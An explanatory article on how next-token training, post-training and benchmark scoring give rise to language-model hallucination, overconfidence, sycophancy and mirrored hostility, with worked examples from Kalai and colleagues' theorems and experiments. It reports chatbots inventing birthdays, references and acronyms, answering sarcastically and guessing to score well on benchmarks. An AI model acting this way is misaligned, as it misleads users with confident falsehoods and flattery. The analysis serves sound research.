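# Why language models hallucinate, mirror user aggression and sound authoritative: what next-token prediction explains and what it does not

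## What does it mean to say that a chatbot predicts the next token?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models. The assistants write fluently on almost any subject, but some of their habits puzzle users. A common explanation is that developers trained the models to continue text, so the models produce what is likely to come next, whether or not it is true or wise.

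The best known of these habits is hallucination, in which a model presents a plausible but false statement as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Chatbots also sound confident whether or not they are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. DeepSeek and Claude gave wrong answers, with nothing in the wording to warn a reader. DeepSeek's reply began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy", while Claude named an investment fund and the stock exchange where it supposedly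 trades.

The last habit is mirroring a user's aggression. For example, a user might type "wrong again, you useless machine", and the chatbot might reply sarcastically when a patient answer would have been enough.

### Tokens and their probabilities

A model's input and output are tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. An algorithm compiles the list beforehand from strings that occur often, so a common word is usually a single token and a rare word is split into several. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers in other fields, puts the usual length of the list at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few chunks rather than as individual letters.

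Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. That is enough to give a probability to a whole text, by multiplication:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the bar means "given". In a made-up example, if "The" has probability 0.05 as an opening, "cat" has 0.01 after "The", and "sat" has 0.1 after "The cat", then "The cat sat" has probability 0.00005. Nobody could store such a number for every text. With a list of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens, as Aboulalaâ (2026) calculates in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Taking the text one token at a time makes the task manageable, because a hundred lists of 50,000 numbers are enough to calculate the probability of any one of these texts.

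### The loss

Training uses text that already exists. At each position the model computes its probabilities from the preceding tokens alone, and the training software compares them with the token that actually came next. The score for that position is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

$$\text{loss}=-\ln p$$

A probability of 1 for the actual next token gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The software then adjusts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. No human has to label the text, because it already contains the token that comes next.

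Suppose a model is predicting what follows "was born on", and each of the 365 dates in a year is a single token. Albert Einstein's birthday, 14 March, appears many times in the training text, and a trained model might put 98% of its probability on that date when the sentence is about him. When training first reaches a sentence about a retired schoolteacher who appears nowhere else, the model has no information about the teacher's birthday. It could spread its probability evenly over the dates, put most of it on one date, or put half of it on the words "an unknown date".

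| What the model does after "was born on" | Probability of the date in the text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein: 98% on 14 March | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Schoolteacher: even spread over 365 dates | 0.0027 | 5.90 |
| Schoolteacher: half on "an unknown date", half spread over the dates | 0.0014 | 6.59 |
| Schoolteacher: 90% on one date, which is wrong | 0.00027 | 8.20 |

The heavy bet is the worst policy, with an average loss of 8.18 even counting the rare lucky hit. The even spread is the best that a model without information can do. Admitting ignorance (third row) also raises the loss, because sentences that begin this way nearly always continue with a date. The loss measures only agreement with the text. As Aboulalaâ puts it, "no term in its objective refers to the world".

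Real models do not always settle at the even spread. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies in *How do language models learn facts?* They compared the models' loss with that of an ideal model that had learned the overall spread of birth dates, employers and so on, but nothing about any individual. The trained models' loss first fell to exactly this level and stayed there for a while. Then the models began to connect facts with people, and at the same point they became overconfident about people who were not in the training data. These were small models trained on artificial text, so the timing may differ elsewhere, but the result is a reason not to read the second row of the table as a description of what trained models do.

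### From probabilities to words

Once the model has computed a probability for each possible next token, a separate procedure called sampling picks one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until sampling picks a token that marks the end. Each chosen token, even a mistaken one, becomes part of the context for every token after it.

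Developers usually adjust the probabilities before the system draws a token. A setting called temperature raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to add up to 1. A low $T$ favours the most probable tokens, while a high $T$ makes the probabilities more even. Many systems also draw only from the most probable tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the probability. Aboulalaâ shows that without this cutoff, if 3% of the probability at each step lies on implausible tokens, an answer of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one.

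None of this helps with the schoolteacher's birthday. The 365 dates are equally probable, so they stay equally probable at any temperature, and a 95% cut-off still leaves 347 of them. The draw will produce one specific date in an ordinary sentence, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A second draw will most likely produce a different date, as happened when Kalai and colleagues asked for a birthday three times.

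The model's probabilities are not faulty here. Calibration means that a stated or computed probability matches how often the model is right: forecasters, for example, are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they announced a 70% chance of rain. A model that gives each date a probability of 1 in 365 is perfectly calibrated about the schoolteacher, but any date it prints is almost certainly false. It could avoid the falsehood by abstaining, which means declining to guess, for example by answering "I don't know".

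Next-token training pushes a model to be calibrated about whether a token comes next, and Aboulalaâ stresses that this is different from whether a statement is true. On a multiple-choice question with a reliable answer key, the two coincide because the next token is the letter of the right answer. In open conversation, they can differ. If most people who write about a topic repeat the same mistake, a well-calibrated model will give the mistake a high probability.

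### From base model to assistant

A model with only this training on a large body of text is called a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. Asked for the capital of France, it may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training text. Verma (2026) gives this example in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the later stages of training, called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as refining the base model for a particular use.

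Developers usually begin with example dialogues that pair a request with a good response. The model still learns to continue text, with the same loss as before, but the text is now a transcript of a helpful assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents one openly published recipe, describes this stage as next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and responses.

Reinforcement learning replaces the target. The model writes its own responses, something scores them, and the software makes high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human preferences the scores go back to people's judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out the standard procedure: people rank several responses to the same prompt, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the rankings, and the chatbot then trains against the reward model's scores, usually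 with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In theory the best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward $r$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a polite and a curt reply were equally probable, the polite one scores one point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The polite reply becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the curt one. Because the reward reweights the old probabilities, a response to which the base model gave almost no chance needs a very large reward to become common.

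For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable results, developers can do without the reward model. A program compares the answer with the known result or runs the tests, and rewards the response if it passes. Flattery is unlikely to raise the reward, though Verma warns that the program may check the wrong thing. How much new ability this training adds is debatable. In Verma's own runs, on a small budget, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. This suggests that the model improved more at choosing among answers it could already produce than at finding new ones.

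After reinforcement learning, the model still outputs a probability for every token, but "prediction" is an odd name for this. Each probability is now the chance that the assistant will write that token next, rather than an estimate of how some existing text continues.

### What the phrase leaves open

"It only predicts tokens" therefore accurately describes the output format and, for base models, the training target. It does not imply that the computation inside is shallow, a matter of which words tend to appear together, though people often take it that way. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the companion site to a book about AI risk, gives the standard reply that a system able to predict a physicist's new answer to a question, the first time that answer appears, would have to be able to do the physics.

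Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares training on next-token prediction to evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about numbers. As evidence, Alexander cites a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network keeps a running count of characters, represents it as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and rotates the curve to compare the count with other quantities. Predicting a line break is literally a next-token task, but the mechanism Claude uses for it is nothing like a table of word frequencies.

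The physics argument is conditional, and the line-break study concerns one narrow skill, so neither shows how much a given answer relies on an elaborate inner model. They do show that the question can't be settled just by saying that a chatbot predicts the next token. Even the most sophisticated inner model would not help with the schoolteacher's birthday, which can't be inferred from anything else in the text.

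Kalai and colleagues (2025) observe that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their argument that base models must make errors relies on the fact that training fits the model to the distribution of text, not on the model producing its output word by word. An explanation that appeals to next-token prediction should be read as referring to this training.

### Two versions of the explanation

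The next-token account is the claim that a behaviour follows from training on next-token prediction. In its narrow form, the account attributes the behaviour to the training of the base model alone, while the wide form adds the effects of post-training. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a 2026 guide for life scientists, offers the wide form. The guide says that models predict plausible continuations and do not retrieve verified facts, and that human feedback then adds sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when that makes answers less accurate.

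The wide form is probably closer to the truth about any real chatbot, but it is much harder to refute than the narrow form. Rewards can train a model to behave in almost any way, so almost any behaviour is compatible with "prediction plus later training" until someone specifies which reward caused it.

If next-token training alone causes these behaviours, base models, which have had no other training, should already show them. They should invent birthdays, keep a hostile exchange hostile, and write false sentences as confidently as true ones. If an assistant has a habit that its base model lacks, the habit must have arisen later.

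Post-training should then weaken or change the habit, because it moves the model away from simply matching text. This follows less strictly, since a reward might happen to favour the same habit. But if a behaviour grows steadily during reinforcement learning, the narrow form cannot explain the growth.

The model's behaviour should also reflect how often facts and styles of writing appear in its training text. A fact that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times in the training loss, so errors should be concentrated in obscure people's birthdays rather than Einstein's. Kalai and colleagues have proved a lower bound on false statements that rests on this idea. The same reasoning applies to temper and tone. Hostile replies should follow hostile messages about as often as they do in the forums and novels that the model trained on, and hedges should be as rare as they are in reference works.

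Finally, the behaviour should follow the context closely, since every probability is conditional on all the preceding text. The same insult should draw a sharper reply in an apparent forum quarrel than in an apparent help-desk log, which has a different persona (the character whose words the model is producing). This is the weakest of the tests because assistants also respond to context after reinforcement learning, so the test is whether their replies shift in the way that the training text would.

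By contrast, a habit that came from rewards would tend to be faint in the base model, grow stronger with more reinforcement learning, and be much the same for common and rare topics. The comparison is difficult in practice because a base model continues a question and does not reliably answer it. Experimenters have to write a text in which an answer naturally comes next, and their choice of text affects the result. Companies also rarely disclose the detailed make-up of their training data. Barolo names the OLMo models as one of the few families whose makers have released everything, including the data. With models like these, anyone can check frequencies in the training data directly.

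## Why does training on text lead to false statements?

The training loss rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. It also penalizes a model heavily for giving a tiny probability to a text that does occur, whereas probability given to texts that never occur raises the loss only by leaving less for the texts that do. A model with no information about the schoolteacher's birthday therefore does best by spreading its probability over all the dates, even though nearly every date it then prints is false. Aboulalaâ links this asymmetry in the loss to hallucination.

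The lack of a term for truth in the loss doesn't by itself prove that a model will state falsehoods. If every sentence in the training text were true, a model that matched the distribution of that text perfectly would produce only true sentences. So would a model that recited training documents at random, or one that answered every question with "I don't know". It is harder to explain why a model that learns well from a large but finite amount of true text should still produce falsehoods.

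Kalai and Vempala gave the first proof of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their example is a sentence about what a named person ate for lunch, where, and on which day. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but if the same predictor writes such sentences by itself, nearly all of them will be false, because nearly all combinations of person, dish, place and day never happened. With Nachum and Zhang, they later extended the proof to questions and abstentions, in the 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in April 2026.

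### Judging statements and writing them

The extended proof starts with the task of telling valid statements from errors, which is easier than writing. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. They divide all the plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about birthdays, into a set $V$ of valid statements and a set $E$ of errors. Each test item has a 50% chance of being drawn from the training distribution, which by assumption contains only valid statements. Otherwise, it is an error chosen uniformly at random from $E$.

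Any language model can attempt this task, because it computes a probability for every text. The rule is to call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The theorem then connects how well the model judges with how often it errs when it writes:

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The left side is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false. $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the threshold rule misjudges. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is tiny for most kinds of fact because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training distribution.

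The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. The model generates each error it wrongly accepts with a probability above $1/|E|$. But each such error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, because the errors share half the test equally. Wrongly accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate when writing as to its error rate on the test.

The other misjudgements are valid statements that the model rejects. If these make up 20% of the training distribution, they make up 10% of the test. The model also puts 20% of its own probability, to within $\delta$, on statements below the threshold. Very little of that can be on valid statements, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each has at most $1/|E|$, so the rest must be on errors.

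For example, suppose the training distribution consists of birthday statements about 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. With 365 possible birthdays per person, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors.

| Model | Items misjudged | $\delta$ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors | Average loss per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has memorised nothing and spreads its probability evenly | 50% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 12.81 |
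| Has memorised 800 birthdays and guesses evenly for the other 200 people | 10% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% | 8.09 |
| Has memorised 800 birthdays and mentions the other 200 people only 1% of the time | 10% | 0.19 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 8.52 |

The last two models have memorised the same birthdays. One rarely mentions people whose birthdays it has not memorised, and it makes a twentieth as many false statements as the other. But statements about those people make up a fifth of the text, so a model that rarely mentions them predicts the text badly. The other model has the lower loss, so next-token training would favour it.

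### Why training keeps the calibration term small

The bound says little about a model with a large $\delta$, so the argument also needs a reason to think that base models have a small one. Kalai and colleagues give a short one. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor $s$, and rescale so that everything adds up to 1 again. The loss changes as $s$ changes, and at $s=1$ the slope of that change is exactly $\delta$ in size:

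$$\delta=\left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average cross-entropy loss and $\hat p_s$ is the rescaled model. If $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the high probabilities slightly up or slightly down reduces the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The model in the table that avoids 200 people has a nonzero $\delta$ because it puts 99% of its probability on statements that make up 80% of the text. Training would push that 99% down, so the model would make more statements about the 200 people it avoids and give more false birthdays.

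The argument assumes a model flexible enough to make such an adjustment and training that runs until no small change helps. Large networks probably come close to meeting both conditions. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and afterward the match was much worse. This supports the argument only indirectly because, as Kalai and Vempala note, calibration over the letters A to D differs from calibration over everything a model might write.

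Developers could measure $\delta$ directly by comparing the fraction of training statements that lies above the threshold with the same fraction for statements the model generates. This is difficult with free text because one fact has many wordings, and the theory concerns the probability of the fact rather than a particular wording.

### Facts that appear only once

The general bound does not specify how large the misclassification rate will be, but for facts that follow no pattern, the rate can be estimated from the training data.

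The estimate comes from a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who developed an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20%. This is because any of the 100 could equally well have been the last she caught, and its species would have been new to her if and only if it appears once in the collection, which is true for 20 of the 100 butterflies.

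Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions and answers. A singleton is a question answered exactly once in the training data, not counting "I don't know" as an answer. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number $N$ of training examples. If ten training sentences give birthdays, eight for Einstein and one each for two schoolteachers, the singleton rate is 0.2, even though two of the three birthdays appear only once.

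The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so that nobody could work out one birthday from the rest. In the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, the central step of the proof is a change in the order of events. Nothing in the training data bears on the birthdays of people who are absent from it, so one may pretend that a lottery assigns those birthdays after training has ended. However the model's threshold rule treats these people's dates, its expected score on them is then 50%. Twice its misclassification rate is therefore about equal to the share of the distribution that the training data missed, and the singleton rate estimates that share. With a probability of at least 99%,

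$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and 100 million training examples, the third term is about 0.015, and the model must err on at least 18% of questions, minus $\delta$. With one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed error rate falls to about 8%. With 100,000 examples, the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. $N$ counts statements of the relevant kind rather than tokens, so the theorem may be uninformative for a narrow topic even when the whole corpus is very large. The *Nature* paper's rule of thumb, that a singleton rate of 20% means errors on at least 20% of birthdays, omits these corrections.

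A small $N$ weakens the guarantee without making the model more accurate. The same theorem includes an upper bound showing that the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can be guaranteed to achieve. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random for everyone else. With 100 million examples, it errs on at most about 20.1% of questions.

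This learner memorises a birthday after seeing it once, so it gets every singleton right. All its mistakes concern people who never appeared in the data, and the number of singletons is only a measure of how many such people there are. A real network may also fail to retain a fact that appeared once in its data, which leads to further errors not included in the theorem's count.

Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text helps less than one might expect. Suppose that when writers in the text discuss a person's birthday, they give a date 70% of the time and write "I don't know" the other 30%. The simple learner reproduces these proportions, so for a person who does not appear in the text, it says "I don't know" 30% of the time and invents a date 70% of the time. The model needs to abstain when it has not learned the answer, but the abstentions in the text reflect what the writers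 did not know.

Training on more text does not necessarily remove the problem either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections whose item frequencies follow a power law, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Unremarkable details in public meeting notes or posts may never appear anywhere else. Developers also delete duplicate documents before training, which leaves some repeated facts appearing only once.

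### Errors with other causes

Birthdays are hard because there is no pattern to learn. Models can also make errors when a pattern exists but they can't represent it or haven't found it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 7. A clear rule gives the right answer, and a program of a few lines can apply it correctly every time. The likely cause of the errors is the same as with the r's in "strawberry". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably.

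The same framework shows that if even the best member of a family of models misjudges many statements, every model in the family must also generate many errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, a technique of the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart and must be wrong at least half the time. More training data would not help, but a model that uses more of the preceding words solves the problem.

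Falsehoods in the training text are the cause that best fits the informal argument. A base model trained on a conspiracy theory often enough will learn to repeat it, because repeating it lowers the loss. The main theorems exclude this cause by assuming that all the text is true, so that nobody can dismiss the result as a matter of bad data. In practice, false training text adds to the errors from other causes. Kalai and colleagues report that later training reduces some errors of this type, such as common misconceptions.

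They discuss two other causes more briefly. Some tasks, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, are too hard for any feasible computation. Some questions, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead, differ from anything in the training text, and the model may answer a more familiar question instead.

These causes need different remedies. A reasoning model can count letters but can't work out a stranger's birthday, and careful editing of the training text would remove false stories but wouldn't make birthdays any more predictable. It is therefore misleading to explain all of a chatbot's false statements by saying that it predicts tokens. The narrow next-token account is strongest for arbitrary facts, where errors follow from fitting the distribution of a finite text, even with ideal data.

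### Experiments on the singleton rate

To test the theory, researchers need to know how often each fact occurs in the training data, so most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often facts repeated. As it rose, the share of generated facts that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50%.

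With perfect calibration, the theorem would require a rise to nearly 100%. The bigram models stayed at half that level, which the bound allows because their miscalibration grew with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied considerably with model type, model size and data, so they treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect and do not check the inequality itself.

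They also tested the calibration term by deliberately miscalibrating some models. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training facts made the bigram models overconfident about those facts. In some cases this halved the rate of false statements, while the singleton rate stayed the same. False statements fell because, as in the birthday table, probability moved from uncertain statements to facts that the model had learned well.

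The pattern was less consistent in small neural networks that Miao and Kearns fine-tuned (trained further) on 10,000 invented biographies. With few singletons, the networks learned faster and hallucinated less. In a model called T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, a model closer in design to today's chatbots, repetition late in training made hallucination worse, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8 to 10%, so the 40% figure should not be taken as a general result. The journal also lists two reviewers whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala, so they appear to have reviewed this test of their own theorem.

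In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned larger models to propose a material's chemical formula from its properties. They varied the share of once-seen chemical systems in the training sets from 0 to 100%. A chemical system is a combination of elements, so water and hydrogen peroxide would count as the same system. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a higher share of once-seen systems led to more false formulas, but also to more correct formulas for materials that were not in the training set.

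The original theory almost rules out such discoveries because it treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for chemistry, where known materials make some new ones more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a set of candidate statements that the data make plausible but do not prove or disprove. If half the candidates a model proposes are true, it will make, on average, one false statement for every discovery. If 10% are true, it will make nine. On this view, the same tendency leads a model to invent birthdays and to make good guesses, so training it never to go beyond its data would prevent both.

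All three sets of experiments support the predicted direction, but they don't directly test the claim about large base models. The bigram models are very simple. T5, GPT-2 and gpt-oss-20b had already been trained extensively before the experiments began, and gpt-oss-20b had also been post-trained. None of the experiments compared the singleton rate in a real pretraining corpus with the errors of the model trained on it. That comparison should be possible for the OLMo models, whose training data are public.

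### Invented references

The best-known hallucinations fit the theorem badly. Chatbots often invent books, articles and court cases, and in 2023 an American court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that a chatbot had made up. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. The chatbots dated the dissertation to 2002, 2005 and 2007, but it is from 2001.

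Yet references should have a low singleton rate, because publications appear on their authors' web pages, in CVs, in library indexes and in the bibliographies of other works. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent references. Their theorem gives only a lower bound on the error rate, so a high error rate on repeated facts does not contradict it, but something else must explain those errors.

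Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models could be the cause. A neural network stores titles in the same parameters as everything else it has learned, and does so less reliably than a database would. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it. Any error about a well-documented fact could also be attributed to a poor model, unless someone measures how well the best model of that size could do. Alternatively, references may be rarer in training data than the argument assumes, at least for the specialised works that users ask about. Counting them in a public corpus would help to decide between the two explanations.

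The user's request may also contribute to false statements. Kalai and Vempala point out that some prompts, such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", have no true completion. A request for three court cases supporting a weak legal argument may have none either, because the cases may not exist. Text that begins with such a request normally continues with a list of names. The first version of the theorem doesn't cover prompts, and the later version assumes that users ask each question as often as it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where that assumption fails.

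When models summarise a document, they also sometimes add details that are not in it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that this must happen, because a system could check each sentence of the summary and discard any that the document does not support.

Where the theorem applies, it doesn't depend on predicting one token at a time. The logarithm of a document's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, so training on next tokens and training on whole documents have the same optimum. The same bound would apply to a program that produced an entire page in one step, if its developers trained it to match the distribution of text. Some researchers have suggested that writing token by token causes errors of its own, because a model may begin a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala accept that this could happen in real networks, which have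 limited computing power, but their proof doesn't rely on it.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They are replying to several writers, including Xu and colleagues (2024), who have argued that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a program that answers questions from a fixed database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does calculations such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it is very badly calibrated as a model of text, as the theorem requires, because real text does not consist mainly of people saying "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala had also written in their earlier paper, despite its title, that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

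The reply is logically sound, but few people would want to use this program. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) also shows that bad calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. It defines a model as one that "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Such a model will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

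They argue that a model can either spread the probability it gives to unseen statements widely or concentrate it on a few. If it spreads the probability widely, most of it falls on false statements, because most unseen statements are false. If it concentrates the probability on a few, it will almost always choose the wrong ones, because it has no information about which are true. Zucchet and colleagues' small models made the second mistake when they became overconfident about unfamiliar people. A model that confidently assigns one date to the retired schoolteacher is badly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't make the date any more likely to be right.

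Within this framework, a model can avoid hallucination completely only by never going beyond its training data. The program with the database does this for its stored answers. Its calculator produces new statements, but these follow the rules of arithmetic, so the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true does not hold for them.

Other theorists use a more abstract setting to study what a program must give up to avoid errors. They define a "language" as a set of strings. The program sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new strings that belong to it. Kalai and colleagues summarise earlier results showing that, for many classes of languages, a program that generalises beyond its examples must either produce some invalid strings or miss part of the valid range. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) adds that, for some collections of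 languages, the error rate can't go below a fixed level, however narrow a range of strings the program produces.

These results differ mainly in what they allow a system to do. If it must say something new about matters that its data don't cover, it will make errors. The theorems don't rule out avoiding these errors by declining to answer, though a system that does so answers fewer questions and may miss some correct guesses. In a December 2025 talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Chatbots that have had this training still guess, and Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on benchmarks that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

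## Why do false statements survive later training?

Developers have partly succeeded in using post-training to remove the guesses that a base model makes. Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early chatbots. They blame much of what remains on benchmark scoring, which gives models higher scores if they guess whenever they are unsure.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

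Suppose a chatbot has an answer that is 60% likely to be right. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, giving the answer earns 0.6 points on average, and saying "I don't know" earns none. Even a random guess at the retired schoolteacher's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test that marks answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining. This is true even if the test-taker is unsure what the grader will accept, because some answer always has a chance of being accepted.

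The calculation changes if errors cost something. With a penalty of 3 points for an error, the same answer is worth

$$0.6\times 1-0.4\times 3=-0.6$$

and the chatbot does better to abstain. In general, if an error costs $L$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p-(1-p)L$. This is positive only when $p$ is above some threshold $t$, and the penalty that produces a given threshold is

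$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the middle penalty as 2.) A tester can create the same incentive without penalties by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering has a higher expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

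The right threshold depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Scoring by accuracy alone doesn't preserve even this ranking, because a wrong answer gets the same score as no answer.

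Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the other 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. On accuracy, o4-mini is almost five percentage points ahead, although it made more than three times as many errors. Deducting a twelfth of a mark for each error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

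When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score without that instruction was not due to having learned fewer facts. Most of the guesses it had withheld were wrong. Answering nearly everything added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of errors.

Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten evaluations used by well-known leaderboards and found that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, a wrong fix scores the same as admitting to being stuck. The exception is WildBench, where other language models grade replies to real users out of 10. The suggested score is 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for one that does not help the user solve the problem.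 An invented answer may therefore score higher than "I don't know" even on WildBench.

### A remedy that lowers accuracy

When models are scored on accuracy, a method that reduces hallucination can appear to make them worse. Kalai and colleagues tested one such method, a consistency check, on SimpleQA with four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. The system returns the first answer if they do and "I don't know" if they don't. The birthdays that DeepSeek invented for Kalai would have failed this check because they differed.

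In the ordinary setting, the prompt contained only the question. In the other, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, the prompt also stated how much credit abstaining would earn compared with a correct answer. The table gives the mean score per question, without and then with the check.

| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
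|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
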